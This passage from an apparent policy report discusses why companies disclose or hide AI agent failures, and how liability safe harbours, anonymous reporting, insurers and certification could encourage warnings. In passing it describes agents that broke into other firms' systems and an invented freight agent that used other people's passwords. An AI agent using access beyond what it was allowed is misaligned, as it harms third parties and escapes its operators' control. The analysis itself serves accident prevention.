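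A company would have to meet conditions to qualify for protection, as with aviation's waiver of penalties. It should have to report a failure soon after discovering it, tell any organisation its agent affected, preserve the trace, and correct the report if it later learns more. The deadline has to count from discovery because some failures stay hidden for months. A company that invents or deliberately omits an important fact should lose all protection, since a false report could lead other firms to fix the wrong thing.

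The main danger is that a safe harbour could weaken companies' incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a control costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a $50 million accident from 4% to 1%. It prevents $1.5 million of expected harm, so a company that must pay for accidents should buy it. If reporting an accident cancelled the company's liability, the company would save nothing by preventing one and might not buy the control. Protecting only the report preserves most of the incentive, because victims can still use the logs and question the engineers.

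Legal protection for reports can still deprive victims of useful evidence. A good report may be the clearest explanation of a failure that anyone ever writes, and without it, victims who did nothing wrong will spend more on experts and sometimes lose cases they should have won. This protection seems acceptable for near misses, where nobody has a claim yet and the company could otherwise have said nothing. It is much harder to justify after serious harm, when the company often has to tell the victims something anyway. So legislators could give near-miss reports strong protection and give reports of serious incidents little beyond the antitrust and contract provisions.

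Protection for near-miss reports still needs a limit, or a company could report the same danger every month and never fix it. The protection could end for any later accident with the same cause if the company had not taken reasonable steps within, say, 90 days. The freight company's March report would stay out of court if the June break-in happened while it was still testing a repair, but the customers could use the report if the company had done nothing by the following spring. Companies would argue about what counts as reasonable, and some faults in a model take longer than 90 days to fix. But a deployer can nearly always narrow an agent's permissions in the meantime, and a company that knows its agent uses other people's passwords should have to do at least that.

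## Commercial reasons for silence, and the role of insurers

Even with a complete legal safe harbour, a company could lose money by warning others about a failure. It would do the work and face the embarrassment, while most of the benefit would go to other firms that pay nothing for the warning. Insurers have a more direct interest in warnings than most outsiders, because an insurer that covers many similar firms saves money whenever a warning prevents a claim.

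### The decision to disclose

Suppose a firm's AI agent has failed, and disclosing the failure would gain the firm B and cost it C. Each of n other firms with similar agents has a probability p of suffering the same failure and losing L. A warning would avert a fraction f of that loss, so the expected saving across those firms is n × p × f × L.

A firm that considers only its own interests discloses if B is greater than C. Society gains if B + n × p × f × L is greater than C. When C falls between those two amounts, the firm stays silent even though a warning would do more good than harm.

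In a hypothetical example, 50 other firms each have a 2% chance of the same failure, so on average one of them will suffer it and lose $10 million. A warning would prevent half of that loss, so the warning is worth $5 million.

| | Disclosure under the firm's name | Anonymous report |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the firm (B) | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Cost to the firm (C) | $2 million | $0.1 million |
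| Firm's net result | −$1.8 million | +$0.1 million |
| Saving at other firms | $5 million | $5 million |
| Society's net result | +$3.2 million | +$5.1 million |

The firm won't disclose under its own name, although doing so would yield a net $3.2 million. It will disclose through an anonymous channel, which cuts the cost to $0.1 million.

The table leaves out some drawbacks of anonymity. An anonymous firm gets no credit for its honesty, so B may fall too, and in this example the firm would go back to staying silent if B dropped below $0.1 million. A report with fewer details may also be less useful, but even if it averted only a quarter of the loss, it would save the other firms $2.5 million.

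Each firm at risk adds $100,000 to the value of the warning, so disclosure that costs $2 million is worthwhile for society only if more than 18 other firms could have the same failure. But some of C isn't a loss to society. If a worried customer moves to a rival, the rival gains much of what the firm loses, so the model probably understates the case for disclosure.

Firms could all be better off if they all disclosed their failures. Suppose each of the 51 firms has one such failure a year, each of a different kind. Each firm would lose $1.8 million by disclosing its own failure and gain $5 million from the other 50 warnings. But a firm that read the warnings and sent none would gain the $5 million without losing the $1.8 million. An exchange could prevent this by warning only its contributors, but this would leave everyone else exposed.

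It could also pay for reports. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models institutions that report to a shared pool, which means supporting more investigations and leaking information to competitors. Under certain conditions, a reward for accurate reports makes honesty each member's best choice. One condition is that the pool is large, so that a single member's reports barely change how many investigations it has to support. A large pool doesn't remove the harm from leaks to competitors, which AI developers seem to worry about most.

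### What disclosure costs

Share prices give a rough measure of the damage to a firm's reputation. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) examined how investors reacted to news of cyber incidents and found less systematic harm to firms' value than earlier research had reported, except after data breaches and incidents at health companies. Executives may therefore overestimate the financial harm from admitting a failure that leaked no data. But the study covers incidents that reached the news, and a firm that keeps a near miss secret avoids even a small fall in its share price.

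Customers may react more strongly than investors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors and malfunctions. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists slower deployments and lost trust among the possible results of agent failures. A developer that describes its failures frankly could lose contracts to a rival that has had as many failures but published none of them.

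City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as moving "neck and neck" towards public listings, soon after both had disclosed break-ins by their agents. A company planning a share offering has more reason to avoid bad news, but it also faces liability if it misleads investors about something important. It will therefore probably disclose serious incidents and say nothing about near misses.

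Filings by listed companies suggest that investors' needs don't lead companies to disclose much useful detail about AI incidents. US companies must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% led to a revision that mentioned the specific incident. Half involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

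Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk more often for technical failures and attacks, in 67% of cases. But these disclosures are typically very general. Meta's annual report of January 2026, for example, warns of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", which gives another firm nothing specific to check. All 1,901 incidents were already in public databases, so the low figures probably have more to do with how little securities law requires than with secrecy.

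How much a warning helps rivals is harder to measure. A firm may have spent months discovering that a training method produces bad behaviour, and a competitor that reads its report can skip that work. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's November assessment. A firm could help rivals less by waiting until the method is out of date, but the warning would become less useful in the meantime.

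### Why some firms publish anyway

Silence is also risky, because the failure may come out later. Suppose the firm in the example would lose $5 million if a journalist revealed that it had hidden the failure. It would lose $1.8 million by disclosing the failure under its own name, so disclosure is cheaper on average once the chance of exposure exceeds 36%. This helps to explain why most of the failures that companies published in 2026 were ones somebody else already knew about.

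Candour can also help to sell a product. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that Anthropic's willingness to talk about danger has set it apart from competitors and become part of its brand. The site adds that the same statements carry legal liability once they appear in a prospectus, the document a company gives to potential buyers of its shares. Anthropic's lawyers may therefore want vaguer statements than its researchers would write. But a company that sells itself on safety would suffer more than most if it were caught hiding a failure.

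Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices fell less after an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. This is only modest evidence that disclosure itself protects companies, because those that disclose may simply be better run. The finding also concerns general warnings about risk, which are much easier to write than an account of what went wrong.

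### Why an insurer would want the warning

If one insurer fully covered 20 of the 50 firms in the example, a warning would save the insurer $2 million in expected claims. It could pay the first firm $1.8 million to cover the net cost of disclosure and still save $200,000. A real insurer would save less, because policies have limits and leave customers to pay part of each loss.

An insurer is more likely to offer a discount than a payment. If the firm paid $1 million a year for its policy, a 25% discount would add $250,000 to B. That is far too little to make up for disclosure under the firm's own name, but more than enough to cover the $100,000 cost of an anonymous report. Discounts therefore work much better with confidential reporting than alone.

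The fullest account of how this could work is the report by Trout and colleagues, whose co-authors include staff of insurers, AI developers and research groups. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and runs a certification standard for agents. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. Trout's commercial interest is a good reason to doubt the report's market forecasts, but it matters less for the account of what insurers ask and learn, because much of that account draws on older kinds of insurance.

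### What insurers ask before they sell a policy

In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to cover a firm and at what price. For an AI agent, Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether it carries out decisions or only recommends them, how closely people supervise it, what it can access, and who in the firm is responsible for it. Underwriters would also ask for test results, incident logs and the firm's procedure for reporting near misses.

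One of the checks, the "rule of two", is that an agent should have no more than two of these abilities: reading untrusted material, accessing private data, and communicating externally or making significant changes internally. The invented freight company's agent had all three, since it could read incoming email, see customers' addresses and log in to other firms' systems. An underwriter could have refused to cover the agent until the company removed one of these abilities or required a person's approval.

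Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and agents change during the year, so Trout and colleagues also want regular outside tests. These would include deliberate attacks on the agent and "chaos testing", in which testers introduce faults into a system to see whether it keeps them from spreading.

If insurers asked for near-miss logs and charged more to firms with full ones, firms would soon learn to record less. An underwriter should probably worry more about a busy agent with an empty log than one with a full log, and should promise not to raise premiums because of a near miss that the firm reported and fixed.

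### What a claim reveals

After a loss, the insurer must find out what happened before deciding whether to pay. Suppose a shop's agent promises customers refunds that the shop doesn't offer, and the policy excludes errors that come from the underlying model. The insurer's investigators could run the same prompts on the model without the shop's software, and check the shop's instructions to the agent and the documents the agent retrieved.

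If the model makes the same mistake without the shop's instructions, every firm that rents it may be exposed; otherwise, the fault is probably local. By working out who should pay, investigators would therefore also learn what other firms need to know. They need good logs, so insurers have a reason to demand them in advance. But Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify such detailed work.

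### From claims to conditions and standards

Anaesthesia is the best precedent for learning from insurance claims. When US anaesthetists' insurance became more expensive in the 1970s, their professional society and insurers started the Closed Claims Project, which looks for common causes in confidential records of malpractice claims. The society based recommended practices on the findings, and anaesthetists who adopted them paid 15–25% less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and drugs presumably helped too, but Trout and colleagues report that experts widely regard the project and similar efforts by insurers as a major cause of the fall.

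Insurers can also support a standard that applies to everyone. In 1894 property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories to study fires caused by electrical equipment. It certified products that passed its tests, and in practice its mark became necessary for getting insurance and selling to retailers. Building codes later required certified products, so people who had never bought a policy also benefited from what the laboratory had learned.

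AIUC is attempting something similar with its standard, AIUC-1. An agent must pass outside tests every quarter to keep its certificate, and AIUC also revises the requirements every quarter. A failure investigators discover in March could become an AIUC-1 test by the summer. ISO 42001, a broader international standard for managing AI, sets no pass mark for such tests and will probably change only about every five years. AIUC-1 dates only from 2025, so it is too early to tell whether certified agents fail less often.

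Certification can also discourage openness. An insurer may refuse a claim if the firm no longer meets the certification standard, so a firm that notices a lapse has a reason to hide it. Insurers would remove most of that reason if they kept the cover in force for a fixed period while the firm fixed a lapse it had reported.

### What cyber insurers achieved

Cyber insurers kept their data to themselves for years. In 2021, after a surge in ransomware attacks, several large insurers formed CyberAcuView, which analyses its members' combined data and shares the results with them. CyberAcuView shows that competitors can pool claims data, but Trout and colleagues attribute the measurable improvements in cyber insurance mainly to stricter underwriting and help with security. For example, insurers gradually agreed to require basic controls such as a second login code.

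Some evidence suggests that such requirements help. In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But the insured firms may have been more careful to begin with, and many scholars doubt that cyber insurance improves security much.

Cyber insurers' existing checklists may not work well for AI agents. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company hopes to supply underwriters with better evidence, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but the general point is plausible. For example, a second login code is more likely to stop a thief with a stolen password than an agent deleting files it has permission to delete.

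### Why insurers have little to share so far

Insurers can pool only the claims they receive, and Allianz's *AI Risk* describes the number of confirmed AI losses as limited, partly because investigators often can't prove that AI was involved. LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a press release from the insurer's commercial division, adds that AI would not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss. Insurers may have recorded some AI losses as ordinary cyber, crime or product liability claims.

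Even a rise in AI claims might reveal little about agents. Allianz's categories also include fraud committed with AI and lawsuits over companies exaggerating what their AI can do. Near misses produce no claims, and claims data can take a year or more to reach underwriters, by which time the firm may have replaced the agent.

Insurers are also withdrawing cover for AI losses. For years, general business policies covered these losses because they did not mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the organisation that drafts standard US policy wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports the chief executive's warning that broad exclusions could create "real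 confusion and uncertainty", though Marsh earns its money by arranging insurance. The main harm to failure sharing is that a firm without cover has no claim to make and no reason to tell an insurer about the failure.

Specialist policies cover agents, with limits of up to $50 million, but few insurers sell them. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model for now, because a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. This exclusion makes financial sense for insurers, but it also removes their direct financial interest in the failures that the most firms share.

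### Insurers' own reasons for silence

Insurers face much the same choice as the firms they cover. An insurer that understands agent failures better than its competitors can set more accurate prices and win the safest customers. It could warn its own 20 customers privately and save its $2 million, leaving the other 30 firms in the example exposed to $3 million of avoidable losses. US antitrust law doesn't prevent insurers from pooling claims, so the obstacle is mainly commercial.

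Trout and colleagues argue that hoarding data makes less sense for AI because the data goes out of date in months. This is only partly convincing, since a few months' advantage can be valuable when everyone is competing for their first customers. Insurers also pay when their clients lose lawsuits, and some have helped clients hide damaging information.

Trout and colleagues conclude that no voluntary system is likely to persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations, and that governments will have to require some disclosure. This seems right for reports that name the developer, but it is too pessimistic about anonymous ones. Trout and colleagues themselves describe anonymity as an easily solvable engineering problem, and pilots have sent anonymous reports to NASA for decades.

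Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, are better placed to get insurers to pool their claims. Cyber insurers pass on about half of their premiums to reinsurers, so one reinsurer may pay for the same failure through several competing insurers. It could require all of them to record claims involving AI agents in a common format and to submit the causes without customers' names. Publishing those causes would cost the reinsurer little and would also inform uninsured firms.
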